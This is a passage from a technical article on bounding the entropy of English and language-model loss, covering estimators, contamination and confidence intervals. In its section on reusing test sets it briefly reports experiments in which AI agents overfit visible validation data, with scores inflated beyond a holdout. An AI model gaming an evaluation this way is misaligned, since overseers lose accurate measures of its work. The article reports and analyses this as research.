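A longer program can therefore go below $H_T$ by at most its extra length. On a dataset of $10^{12}$ tokens, an extra gigabyte of program could lower the loss by at most 0.008 bits per token.

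This definition settles how to treat encrypted messages and other strings that no feasible predictor could decode. A model that treats them as random has nothing left to learn within its budget, even if its loss is far above the true entropy. But the definition does not give the floor for ordinary text. Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use the validation loss of the one with the shortest total description. A better program within the same limit might have a much lower loss.

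The floor also changes with $T$, and not always smoothly. On rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that worked through the intermediate rows. The step-by-step networks did worse at small budgets but better above a certain budget, where the total description length dropped abruptly. Extrapolating from the smaller budgets would not have predicted this drop.

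A mathematical proof also cannot establish that a particular corpus has no short description. By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, every formal system has a constant $C$ such that the system cannot prove for any specific string that its shortest program is longer than $C$ bits. Finzi and colleagues note that $C$ is often no more than a few thousand bits, although almost all long strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

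A universal reference predictor cannot supply the lower bound either. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) shows how to construct, for any computable predictor, a binary sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the construction computes the predictor's probabilities to within 1/6 and outputs the symbol that seems less likely. The predictor always gives the actual symbol a probability below 2/3, so its log loss is above 0.405 nats per symbol. All of this loss is excess, because another program can run the same construction and predict every symbol correctly.

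### Consistent estimators have no deadline

One obvious objection is that statisticians have consistent entropy estimators, which converge to the true value as the data grow. For example, Lempel–Ziv codes, the family behind the zip format, compress text by pointing back to earlier occurrences of the same string. Their code length per symbol converges to the entropy rate of any stationary source that is also ergodic, meaning that a single long sample reveals its statistics.

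Consistency does not contradict the hidden-list argument. A consistent estimator converges to the true entropy of each source, but no single sample size $N$ makes it accurate for all sources. For any fixed list of $M$ documents, repeats become common once $N$ is well above $\sqrt{M}$, and the estimate approaches the list's entropy as $N$ grows. But for every $N$ there is a longer list whose samples would still look like samples from the original distribution.

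Antos and Kontoyiannis prove that, for independent draws, the entropy of the observed frequencies converges to the true entropy for every distribution on a countable set of outcomes, but that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any estimator and any sequence of error targets that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the ratio of the expected error to the target is unbounded as the sample grows. They prove this second result for an infinite set of possible outcomes, and say only that they anticipate similar results for dependent data such as text.

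Their proof relies on rare events that can add entropy without appearing in the sample. Suppose one document in a million is a long file that takes a million nats to encode, about two megabytes at 0.5 nats per byte. If the file is new each time, it adds 1 nat to the average entropy per document. If it is always the same file, it adds almost nothing. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no such file, and it then gives no evidence about whether the file is new each time. *Results on Shannon Entropy Estimation in Infinite Alphabets* (2017) calls consistency remarkable because entropy is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the probabilities can change it a great deal.

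Even when a convergence rate exists, it can be very slow. Antos and Kontoyiannis analyse an estimator related to Lempel–Ziv codes. It finds the shortest opening string that does not recur later in the sample and divides $\log_2 n$ by that string's length. For independent draws whose log probabilities have finite variance, the estimator's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. By their formula, the typical error for the 0.7 coin is about 0.08 nats after a million flips and 0.06 after $10^{12}$. Someone who knows that the flips are independent can count the heads instead, which gives a typical error of 0.0004 nats after a million flips.

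### Assumptions that give a lower bound

Counting works so well for the coin because there are only two outcomes and every flip is independent. For any finite set of outcomes, the error of the frequency-based estimate shrinks like $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $-\ln p(X)$. For the 0.7 coin, $\sigma$ is 0.39 nats, so 10,000 flips give the entropy to within about 0.004. Independence is essential because it rules out a table that fixes each flip by its position. The number of outcomes also has to be small relative to the data. McAllester and Stratos point out that methods which assume fewer outcomes than samples avoid the problem of large entropies, because the entropy is then below $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The number of possible documents is far too large for that assumption to hold.

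A limit on memory brings text closer to the coin. If each symbol depends only on the previous $m$ symbols, a property known as a Markov order of $m$, the relevant contexts repeat and the analyst can count what follows each one. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sufficient sample size when the number of contexts $M_x$ and the number of symbols $M_y$ are known:

$$
n \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2^{M_xM_y}-2}{\alpha}.
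$$

If the number $n$ of independent pairs of context and symbol is large enough, the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For an alphabet of 27 symbols, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, about 10 million pairs are enough if only the previous symbol matters, and they give the conditional entropy to within 0.11 nats. If the previous five symbols matter, the same guarantee requires about 5.4 trillion pairs, and the error in the conditional entropy can be as large as 0.24 nats.

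Scheibner and colleagues measured a long decline in code lengths for English, which makes a short memory a doubtful assumption. If the true memory is longer than $m$, the result is a lower bound on the entropy given $m$ symbols, and the irreducible loss with more context may be well below that bound.

Repeated draws from the same context can give a lower bound on the entropy without assuming a small alphabet or a short memory. A lookup table would return the same answer every time, so two different answers show that the source is random at that point. The probability that two independent draws differ is a lower bound on the entropy in nats. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, this bound is 0.42, and the true entropy is 0.611. However, an ordinary text corpus rarely contains a second draw from the same context.

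## Measuring held-out loss so that it is a valid upper bound

A predictor's expected loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the irreducible loss, but the measured loss can be higher or lower than the expected loss. If the model has already seen some of the test text, or if the sample is unusually easy, the measured loss can fall below the irreducible loss and no longer be an upper bound. Short contexts and changes in the text over time usually raise the measured loss, which leaves the bound valid but loose.

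### The procedure

1. Take documents written after the model's training data ends. A recent crawl date is not enough, because new pages quote and repost old ones.
2. If no newer text is available, hold out whole documents. Passages from one document share names, facts and phrases, so a model that trained on half of it has an advantage on the other half.
3. Search the training data for exact and near copies of the test documents and drop any matches.
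4. Fix the context length, and leave the first tokens of each window unscored.
5. Add up the loss on all scored text and divide by the number of bytes scored.
6. Compute an interval by resampling whole documents.

A test set stays new only for a while. *When to Review* (2026) tested a version of Llama 3.2 on TemporalWiki, a 2022 benchmark built from dated snapshots of Wikipedia. The model's training data extended past those snapshots, so the test could measure only how well the model retained old facts.

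Step 5 pools all documents by dividing their total loss by their total bytes. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for training language models on web text as it changes over time, pools losses in the same way but divides by tokens instead of bytes. Averaging each document's loss per byte gives a different number. If a 1,000-byte page has a loss of 0.6 nats per byte and a 9,000-byte page has 0.3, the pooled loss is 0.33 and the average is 0.45. Only the pooled loss corresponds to the size of the compressed file.

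### The August 2026 sample

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues built a test set along these lines from the August 2026 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They selected pages that mentioned a date between June and August, then applied cleaning rules like C4's to keep long English prose. To limit differences between publishers, they used only groups of web domains that also appear in C4 and took one document from each group. They then used a fixed shuffle to pick the test documents.

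Each of the 96 segments is the first 1,025 tokens of a document under one tokenizer, converted back into text. Every model splits that text with its own tokenizer and reads up to 1,024 tokens. The first 64 serve only as context, which leaves about 4,500 scored bytes per document. The developers of most of the strongest models do not publish their training data, so nobody else can do step 3 for them. The dates are therefore the main protection against leaks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues caution that their filter does not guarantee when a page was written, or exclude older quotations and boilerplate.

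| Model | August 2026 sample (nats per byte) | C4 validation (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.3337 | not measured |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.3402 | not measured |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.3527 | 0.4174 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.3656 | 0.4304 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.3736 | 0.4421 |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.3848 | 0.4510 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3952 | 0.4795 |

The lowest loss, 0.3337 nats, gives the tightest upper bound. It is only 0.0165 nats above 0.3173, the central estimate of the floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to the losses of smaller models on the same text. An error of one or two hundredths of a nat is therefore about as large as the excess loss itself.

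### A few tokens can dominate

Log loss has no maximum, so a few badly predicted tokens can make up much of the average. Scheibner and colleagues found that per-token losses have a nearly exponential upper tail and that many are close to zero. If the distribution were exactly exponential, the hardest tenth of the tokens would account for 33 per cent of the total loss. The real share is probably larger because so many tokens have almost no loss.

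A token that the model gives a probability of $10^{-30}$ has a loss of 69 nats, and a single token given probability zero makes the average loss infinite. The safe fix is to mix the model's prediction with a uniform distribution. With a uniform weight of 0.001 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, no token's loss can exceed 18.4 nats, and mixing raises the average loss by at most 0.001 nats per token. The mixture is itself a predictor, so its loss is still an upper bound.

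Capping the losses themselves, or discarding outliers, can make the bound invalid. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9999 on the 0.7 coin has an expected loss of 2.76 nats. Capping every loss at 1 nat lowers the average to 0.30, well below the entropy of 0.611, because the capped losses no longer correspond to probabilities that add up to one.

### Leaked text

Without a leak, a predictor has almost no chance of beating the true distribution on the same text. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities that the true distribution and the predictor give to the whole test text. If the predictor does not depend on the text, then

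$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le 1
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\Pr\left(\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \ge t\right) \le e^{-t}.
$$

The second step is Markov's inequality. The term $\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ is the number of nats by which the predictor beats the true distribution. The August sample has 432,878 scored bytes under the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models. An advantage of 0.0001 nats per byte would total 43 nats, which has a probability below $10^{-18}$.

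The upper bound assumes that the predictor does not depend on the held-out text, so leaked text can invalidate it. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.35 nats per byte on 90 new documents and 0.05 on six of the same length that it has memorized. Its measured loss is 0.331, which is too low to be an upper bound if the irreducible loss is 0.34.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately added test data to the training data. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve to the test loss against training compute. The curve's constant term fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a test loss below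 3.594, although one copy made up only about one token in 5,000 of the largest model's training data.

The 3.594 figure is extrapolated from five small models, and a much larger clean model might also get below it, so these losses do not prove that a single copy takes a model below the entropy. They do show that log loss is very sensitive to leaks. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved the problems about as accurately as clean models did, so an accuracy check could miss a leak that distorts the loss.

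Other experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest ways to detect heavy contamination:

- Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought accuracy back down to the level of clean models.
- Further training on fresh web text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones.
- Fine-tuning on separate MATH training problems lowered the test loss of models with fewer than ten copies and raised it for those with more.

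The loss on rare phrases may be another clue. *Forking* (2026) studied an architecture change that widened the gap between training and validation loss when the model trained on repeated data. Rare token sequences accounted for a substantial share of the extra gap.

Some leaks are found only after the loss has been measured. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that 6,992 rows of text used for loss measurements were later found in the training history, and it no longer treats those measurements as clean evidence. It also warns that text absent from the current training run may have been in the parent model's training data, and that different rows may come from the same document. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that larger models recognize more documents as duplicates, so a near-duplicate filter that suits a small model may leave in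 text that is effectively familiar to a large one.

Text can appear in both the training and test data because the source repeats itself, rather than because of a leak. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) describes an artificial language whose test set has a million samples but only ten different strings. Nearly 96 per cent of the samples are "a" or "aa", and both strings are in the training data. The paper criticizes the test because a model that has memorized these two strings will score well without having learned the language's rules. But if the samples are fresh draws from the source, the loss is still a valid upper bound for that source. The same is true of licences and cookie notices, which recur across web pages.

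Correcting a contaminated score is less reliable than removing the leaked text. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) simulated several corrections on question-answering benchmarks. On one benchmark with heavy random contamination, uncorrected scores had an error of 4.6, and the best methods reduced it to about 1.5. In a harder case with non-random contamination, the error was 14.0 without correction and 7.9 with the best method. A corrected loss would also be an estimate, not an upper bound.

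### Using one test set many times

Choosing the best of many models on the same test text weakens the bound only slightly. For $K$ models fixed in advance, the probability that at least one beats the true distribution by $t$ nats is at most $Ke^{-t}$. Selection can therefore gain only about $\ln K$ nats over the whole text. For a million models that is 13.8 nats, or 0.00003 nats per byte on the August sample. The winner's measured loss may still underestimate its expected loss, because the winner may happen to suit these particular documents.

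If researchers use each score to design the next model, $K$ has to include every model they could have reached. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, limited this number by telling an AI research agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. With 50 attempts, about 14 million histories lead to a seventh improvement, so $\ln K$ is 16.5 nats. Their guarantees assume a loss between 0 and 1, so they do not cover raw log loss, but the argument above does not need that assumption.

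Experiments also suggest that ordinary reuse of a test set is fairly harmless, although most of them measure accuracy rather than loss. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five classification benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 training configurations and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same configuration in almost half the runs. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark they examined most closely, the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

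Reuse does far more harm when the test set is small or the designer can see its contents. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI system's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six systems used for feedback fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 models scored over 10 per cent better on that data than on a separate holdout. An agent that can see the data can build the answers into its model, so $K$ is practically unlimited and the data leaks into the model.

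### Drift, and why C4 looks harder

Web text changes from year to year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three training corpora built from Common Crawl and found that documents have become longer and easier to compress. Models also generalize less well as the gap between training and test dates grows, and the effect is stronger when they train on older text and predict newer text than the reverse. These changes therefore make the bound on new text looser, but it remains valid.

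DeepSeek-V3-Base has a loss of 0.430 nats per byte on C4, which comes from a 2019 crawl, and 0.366 on the August sample. C4 has been public for years, so the model could have memorized parts of it, which would lower its loss there. We cannot tell from these two losses whether it did. Memorization might have reduced its loss on C4 from 0.50 to 0.43, or the model might have memorized nothing and the C4 passages are simply harder to predict.

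All five models tested on both samples did worse on C4, by 0.065 to 0.084 nats per byte. The August pages may be easier because web text has become more compressible, or because the selection favoured dated prose. Language models may also have written some of the pages, and Scheibner and colleagues cite evidence that models predict many tokens of machine-generated text with near certainty. Separating memorization from difficulty would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on the C4 passages, as in the MATH experiment.

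### Short contexts and alternative tokenizations

Suppose the first 64 tokens of a 1,024-token window, which have the least context, each have a loss 1 nat higher than the rest. Including them raises the average by 0.0625 nats per token, or about 0.013 nats per byte, which is most of the 0.0165 gap between the best model and the fitted floor. Leaving them unscored removes this part of the error, but the remaining tokens still have at most 1,023 tokens of context.

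Overlapping windows give every scored token a long context but require more computation. In a separate experiment on books, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored at most 128 tokens per pass, so with a 2,048-token context limit, each scored token had at least 1,921 tokens before it. To see whether a longer context would tighten the bound, an analyst can plot the loss against position in the window, as Scheibner and colleagues did, and check whether it is still falling at the end.

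Most strings have more than one tokenization, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. Suppose a model gives "ab" a probability of 0.50 as a single token and 0.02 as two separate letters. The loss on the string is $-\ln 0.52 = 0.654$ nats, but scoring only the single token gives $-\ln 0.50 = 0.693$ nats. Scoring one tokenization, as is usual, therefore makes the loss slightly too high, so it is still a valid upper bound.

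When each model reads a fixed number of tokens, models with different tokenizers are also scored on slightly different amounts of text. On the August sample, the Qwen models were scored on 429,055 bytes and the Pythia models on 432,878, a difference of 0.9 per cent. Scoring only the bytes that every model covers would remove this difference.

### How wide the interval is

The August sample has 92,160 scored tokens under Pythia's tokenizer but only 96 independent documents. Tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard to predict together, so the confidence interval has to reflect variation between documents. The analyst can compute it with the bootstrap, by drawing 96 documents from the sample with replacement, dividing their total loss by their total bytes, repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95 per cent of the results. If a sample has several passages from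 each book, as in the experiment on books, the analyst should resample books rather than passages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues resample books in that experiment, but they give no intervals for the losses in the table above.

Suppose the loss varies between documents of similar length with a standard deviation of 0.12 nats per byte. With 96 documents, the standard error is $0.12/\sqrt{96} = 0.012$, and the 95 per cent interval is about ±0.024, or 0.310 to 0.358 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. This margin is larger than the 0.0165 gap between the model's loss and the fitted floor, and halving the assumed standard deviation would still leave a margin of ±0.012. At the full 0.12, reducing the margin to ±0.002 would take about 14,000 documents.

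If individual token losses have a standard deviation of 2.3 nats, treating the tokens as independent gives a margin of ±0.003 nats per byte, which is between seven and eight times too narrow.

Part of this error cancels when two losses are measured on the same documents, because an easy sample lowers both. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues can therefore use 0.3337 as an upper bound on an irreducible loss fitted to the same 96 segments. For similar web pages in general, the bound must be higher to allow for sampling error. Under the assumed spread, a one-sided 95 per cent bound is 0.354.

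The upper limit from the bootstrap can still be too low, because the bootstrap cannot account for kinds of document missing from the sample. Suppose one page in 200 is random characters with a loss of 3 nats per byte. Such pages add about 0.013 to the expected loss, but a sample of 96 has a 62 per cent chance of containing none. The margin of error from McAllester and Stratos covers such cases. However, with token losses capped at 18.4 nats, that margin is ±0.54 nats per byte for 96 documents, which is more than the loss of any model in the table.

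## Estimating entropy directly from samples

Held-out loss gives an upper bound on entropy, and how tight that bound is depends on the predictor. Statisticians can also estimate entropy without a trained predictor, by counting how often each outcome occurs. This works well when the samples far outnumber the possible outcomes, as with the coin, but poorly with long contexts, where almost every outcome is new.

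### The plug-in estimator and its bias

The plug-in estimator is the entropy of the observed frequencies. If symbol $y$ makes up a fraction $\hat p(y)$ of $n$ samples, the estimate is $\hat H = \sum_y \hat p(y)\ln\frac{1}{\hat p(y)}$. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) applied it to published frequency tables. For an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, Shannon obtained 4.03 bits per character from single characters, 3.32 for a character given the previous one, and about 3.1 given the previous two.

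Like a training loss, the estimate is too low on average. The size of the bias follows from rewriting the estimate as

$$
\hat H = \sum_y \hat p(y)\ln\frac{1}{p(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p).
$$

The first term averages to the true entropy, so the bias is minus the expected KL divergence. When every symbol appears many times, $\hat p$ is close to $p$, and the divergence is about $\frac12\sum_y (\hat p(y)-p(y))^2/p(y)$. The variance of $\hat p(y)$ is $p(y)(1-p(y))/n$. For $K$ symbols, this gives

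$$
\mathbb{E}[\hat H] - H \approx -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_y \bigl(1-p(y)\bigr) = -\frac{K-1}{2n}.
$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sample of a million, the bias is about −0.025 nats. That is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but knowing the entropy of single tokens helps little in estimating how well a model could predict them in context.

Estimating the lowest possible loss for predicting a token from the one before it requires the entropy of pairs. With 2.5 billion possible pairs and a million samples, the formula gives a bias of −1,250 nats, which is impossible because the entropy of that many pairs is at most 21.6 nats. The formula does not apply here because most pairs never appear in the sample. The plug-in estimate cannot exceed $\ln n$, which is 13.8 nats for a million samples.

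The $\ln n$ ceiling makes the next token look far too predictable when the context is long. The conditional entropy is the entropy of blocks of $m$ tokens minus the entropy of blocks of $m-1$ tokens. Once nearly all the sampled blocks of both lengths are different, both entropy estimates are close to $\ln n$, so their difference is close to zero whatever the source.

In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) estimated entropies for context lengths of one to six and extrapolated them with an exponential curve. The result was 0.716 bits per word for 11.5 million words of written American English. At 5.5 characters per word, counting the space, that is 0.13 bits per character, less than a third of the lowest model loss in the previous section. For two samples of machine-written text, the extrapolated entropy was negative, which is impossible. Scharringhausen acknowledges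 the undersampling. An alphabet of 45 characters has about 4 million combinations of length four and 8.3 billion of length six.

Counting is precise when the alphabet is small. When Scheibner and colleagues measured the dependence between distant characters, they had 8,649 possible pairs and about a billion samples. They expected a systematic error of roughly the number of possible pairs divided by the number of samples, or 0.00001 bits.

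### Corrections for unseen symbols

Several estimators are designed to remove the bias. Their weaknesses are easiest to see in a sample of a million text blocks with no repeats, which is usually what happens when the blocks are long.

- **Miller–Madow** adds $(\hat K-1)/2n$ to the plug-in estimate, where $\hat K$ is the number of symbols that appeared. It works when few symbols are missing. Since $\hat K$ cannot exceed $n$, it never adds more than half a nat.
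- **Grassberger's estimator** replaces the logarithm of each count with a function chosen to cancel most of the bias at small counts. A symbol that appeared once contributes more than under the plug-in formula, but the estimate still cannot exceed $\ln n + 1.27$.
- **Chao–Shen** uses the share of samples that appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of the unseen symbols. It scales down the observed frequencies to make room for them and gives rare symbols extra weight. It fails when the unseen symbols are much rarer than the seen ones, because the sample does not show how many of them share that probability.
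- **Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek** is a Bayesian estimator. It needs the number of possible symbols, and its prior treats all entropies up to the maximum as roughly equally likely. If the symbols have similar probabilities, it can work from the first few repeats, which appear after about $\sqrt K$ samples. Without repeats, the answer comes from the prior. It can also be badly off for distributions with long tails, such as word frequencies.

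| Estimator | Estimate from a million different blocks (nats) |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 13.8 |
| Miller–Madow | 14.3 |
| Grassberger | 15.1 |
| Chao–Shen | 27.6 |
| Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek | Depends on the prior and the assumed number of blocks |

The Chao–Shen estimator is undefined here, so its figure uses a common fix that treats one block as a repeat. The first four figures depend only on the sample size, so they would be the same for 20-token blocks with an entropy of 40 nats and 1,000-token blocks with an entropy of 2,000 nats.

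### How many samples the best estimator needs

The plug-in estimator needs many more than $K$ samples to be accurate for every distribution on $K$ symbols. Valiant and Valiant (2011) proved that the best possible estimator needs about $K/\ln K$, and that none can do with fewer. Jiao and colleagues (2015) and Wu and Yang (2016) then found how fast the error can shrink. Up to constant factors, the lowest worst-case error is

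$$
\frac{K}{n\ln K} + \frac{\ln K}{\sqrt n},
$$

whereas the plug-in estimator has $K/n$ in place of the first term. Their estimators keep a corrected plug-in formula for common symbols. For rare symbols they replace $-p\ln p$, which is very steep near zero, with a polynomial, because polynomials of $p$ can be estimated from counts without bias.

The improvement is a factor of $\ln K$, which is small compared with the increase in data needed for a longer context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $K/\ln K$ is about 120 million for pairs, 3.9 trillion for triples and $1.4\times10^{17}$ for blocks of four. A corpus of a trillion tokens is therefore ample for pairs but too small for triples. These are worst-case requirements. A particular source may need less data, but the analyst would have to know that in advance.

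Successive tokens in a text are not independent samples, so Han and colleagues (2018) proved a version of the result for first-order Markov chains. Estimating the entropy rate of a chain with $S$ symbols takes about $S^2/\ln S$ observations, while the plug-in estimator needs at least $S^2$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 230 million instead of 2.5 billion. The result requires that the influence of past symbols fade fairly quickly and that the chain have the same statistics when run backwards. English sentences don't meet the second condition.

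Han and colleagues applied their estimators to two collections of English, the Penn Treebank and the One Billion Word benchmark, to set a target for language models. The estimates use contexts of a few words, so even a perfect estimate would only be an upper bound on the irreducible loss with a longer context. The samples are also too small for the guarantee to apply. The One Billion Word benchmark has about 800,000 distinct words, so $S^2/\ln S$ is 47 billion, far more than the roughly one billion words in the benchmark.

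### Matches, compressors and context trees

Other estimators don't fix a block length in advance. *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families* uses one based on Lempel–Ziv compression, because the number of block probabilities to estimate grows exponentially with block length. Such match-length estimators resemble the one Antos and Kontoyiannis analysed, but they average the length of the shortest string not seen before over many positions.

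Match-length estimators converge slowly because match length grows only with the logarithm of the amount of text. If English has an entropy rate of 1 bit per character, a typical match in a million characters is about 20 characters long. Matches of 100 characters would require about $10^{30}$ characters of text. These estimators therefore use only short contexts on any real corpus.

*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) compares several compressors on the Brown Corpus, a sample of 500 American documents from 1961 with 5.96 million characters. A code based only on character frequencies used 4.46 bits per character. The Lempel–Ziv program that came with UNIX used 4.43, and an improved version used 4.20. The paper's own language model, which predicts each word from the previous two, used 1.75. Most of this difference comes from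 prior knowledge, since the model had trained on 583 million words of other text and the Lempel–Ziv programs had no prior training. Kontoyiannis raises the same issue in a note on why people estimate the entropy of English so much more efficiently than machines. People have also read a great deal of English before the test begins.

Context-tree weighting makes better use of a short text. It averages the predictions of all models that use a variable number of preceding symbols, up to a maximum, and so is a Bayes predictor for that class. Learning separate probabilities for each context takes extra bits, as it did for the coin with an unknown bias. PPM, another compressor, uses the longest context that has occurred before and falls back to shorter ones when there is no match. *A large quantitative analysis of written language* uses PPM's compression rate as an upper bound on the entropy rate.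 A language model trained on more text almost always gives a tighter bound.

Work on repeated strings has not removed the problem. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* counts repeated blocks in novels to estimate Rényi entropies. At the orders used there, these give extra weight to common blocks and never exceed the ordinary entropy. In one novel of 586,533 characters, some strings of nearly 60 characters occurred more than once. But the estimated entropies rise sharply as they approach the limit set by the length of the text. A power of the block length and a power of its logarithm both fitted the corrected estimates well, with the first tending to fit better for shorter novels and the second for longer ones. The paper leaves out the linear term, whose slope is the entropy rate, because it could not be separated reliably from the rest at these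 lengths.

### Extrapolating to infinite text

Because compression improves with more text, researchers have tried to extrapolate the compression rate to infinite length. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Takahira and colleagues (2016) did this with gigabytes of newspaper text and estimated 1.32 bits per character. The usual curve is a power law with a constant, $f(n) = An^{\beta-1}+h$. Takahira and colleagues also tried its exponential, $\exp(An^{\beta-1}+h)$, whose limit is $e^h$. Switching to the exponential alone lowered the estimate for English by roughly 0.2 bits.

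Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, used neural networks instead of compressors. They found that the loss fell towards a positive constant, following a power law in both the amount of training data and the context length. Extrapolating both to infinity gave 1.12 bits per character, which they present as a new upper bound on the entropy rate. Such an extrapolation estimates the limiting loss for one family of models, and a better family could reach a lower one.

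### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon's guessing game uses a human reader as the predictor. The reader sees the text so far and guesses the next character until they get it right. The game replaces each character with the number of guesses it took. In one of Shannon's examples, the reader needed one guess for 79 of 102 characters and more than five guesses for only eight.

These numbers contain the same information as the text. An identical twin who made the same guesses in the same situations could work through the list and recover every character. The conditional entropy of the text therefore equals that of the numbers. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of characters that took $i$ guesses at a given context length. Shannon proved that the conditional entropy $H$ lies between two quantities:

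$$
\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}.
$$

The upper bound is the entropy of the numbers when we ignore everything that came before them. Ignoring information cannot lower entropy, so the bound holds for any reader who guesses consistently, even if the guesses are poor.

The lower bound comes from sorting the probabilities in each context from largest to smallest and slicing them into flat distributions. A flat distribution over $i$ characters has an entropy of $\log_2 i$, and the slices of width $i$ have a total weight of $i(q_i-q_{i+1})$. The entropy of the recombined distribution is at least the weighted average of the slices' entropies.

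The bounds can be far apart even when the alphabet has only two characters. Suppose the first guess is right three times out of four, so $q_1 = 0.75$ and $q_2 = 0.25$. The upper bound is then 0.811 bits and the lower bound is 0.5. Two different sources can produce these same guess counts and have entropies equal to the two bounds. The entropy is 0.811 if every character is a flip of a coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads, and 0.5 if half the characters are certain and half are fair coin flips.

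The lower bound also requires the reader to guess in the true order of probability. Suppose the preceding text determines every character, but the reader's first guess is wrong a quarter of the time. The guess counts are again 0.75 and 0.25, so the formula still gives a lower bound of 0.5 bits, although the entropy is zero. Using this bound to judge how close a predictor is to optimal therefore assumes that the human reader ranks the characters optimally. Shannon acknowledged that his proof covers only an ideal predictor, but he argued from rough calculations that the bound is loose enough to more than offset human mistakes.

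Shannon's main experiment used 100 passages of 15 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. In a similar test, the reader knew the preceding 100 characters. The reader could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. According to Ren and colleagues, the only reader was Shannon's wife. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80 per cent of the time, and the entropy bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. With 14 characters of context, they were 1.2 and 2.1.

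Shannon had only 100 observations at each context length, so the plug-in bias affects his upper bound too. If ten different guess counts occurred, the bias would be about $9/200$ nats, or 0.065 bits. Ren and colleagues found an error of similar size when they repeated the game online with 683 people and 172,954 predicted characters. Their extrapolated upper bound averaged 1.340 bits per character for random subsets of 100 sessions, compared with 1.412 for 1,000 sessions. The middle 90 per cent of estimates from the 100-session subsets ranged from 1.124 to 1.467.

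The lowest upper bound that Ren and colleagues measured directly was 1.407, with 69 characters of context. Their main estimate, 1.22, is extrapolated from the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character. This selection favours skilled readers, as intended, but it also favours easy sentences and lucky guesses, so 1.22 is not a valid upper bound for the whole set of sentences. Participants could also have searched for the text online, which would have the same effect as leaked test data.

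### Betting on the next character

A guess doesn't show how confident the reader is. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. The reader starts with a capital of 1 and divides all of it among the 27 characters before each one appears. The bet on the correct character pays 27 for 1, and the rest is lost. If $b_t$ is the fraction bet on the character that appears at step $t$, the capital after $n$ characters is $S_n = \prod_t 27\,b_t$, so

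$$
\log_2 27 - \frac1n\log_2 S_n = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \log_2\frac{1}{b_t}.
$$

The right-hand side is the reader's average log loss when the bets are treated as probabilities. Dębowski (2018) gives a theorem that, in the long run, this loss is almost surely no lower than the entropy rate. A reader who knew the true probabilities and bet according to them would reach the entropy rate. For most sources, guessing cannot give the exact entropy rate, even with unlimited data, because its upper and lower bounds do not meet.

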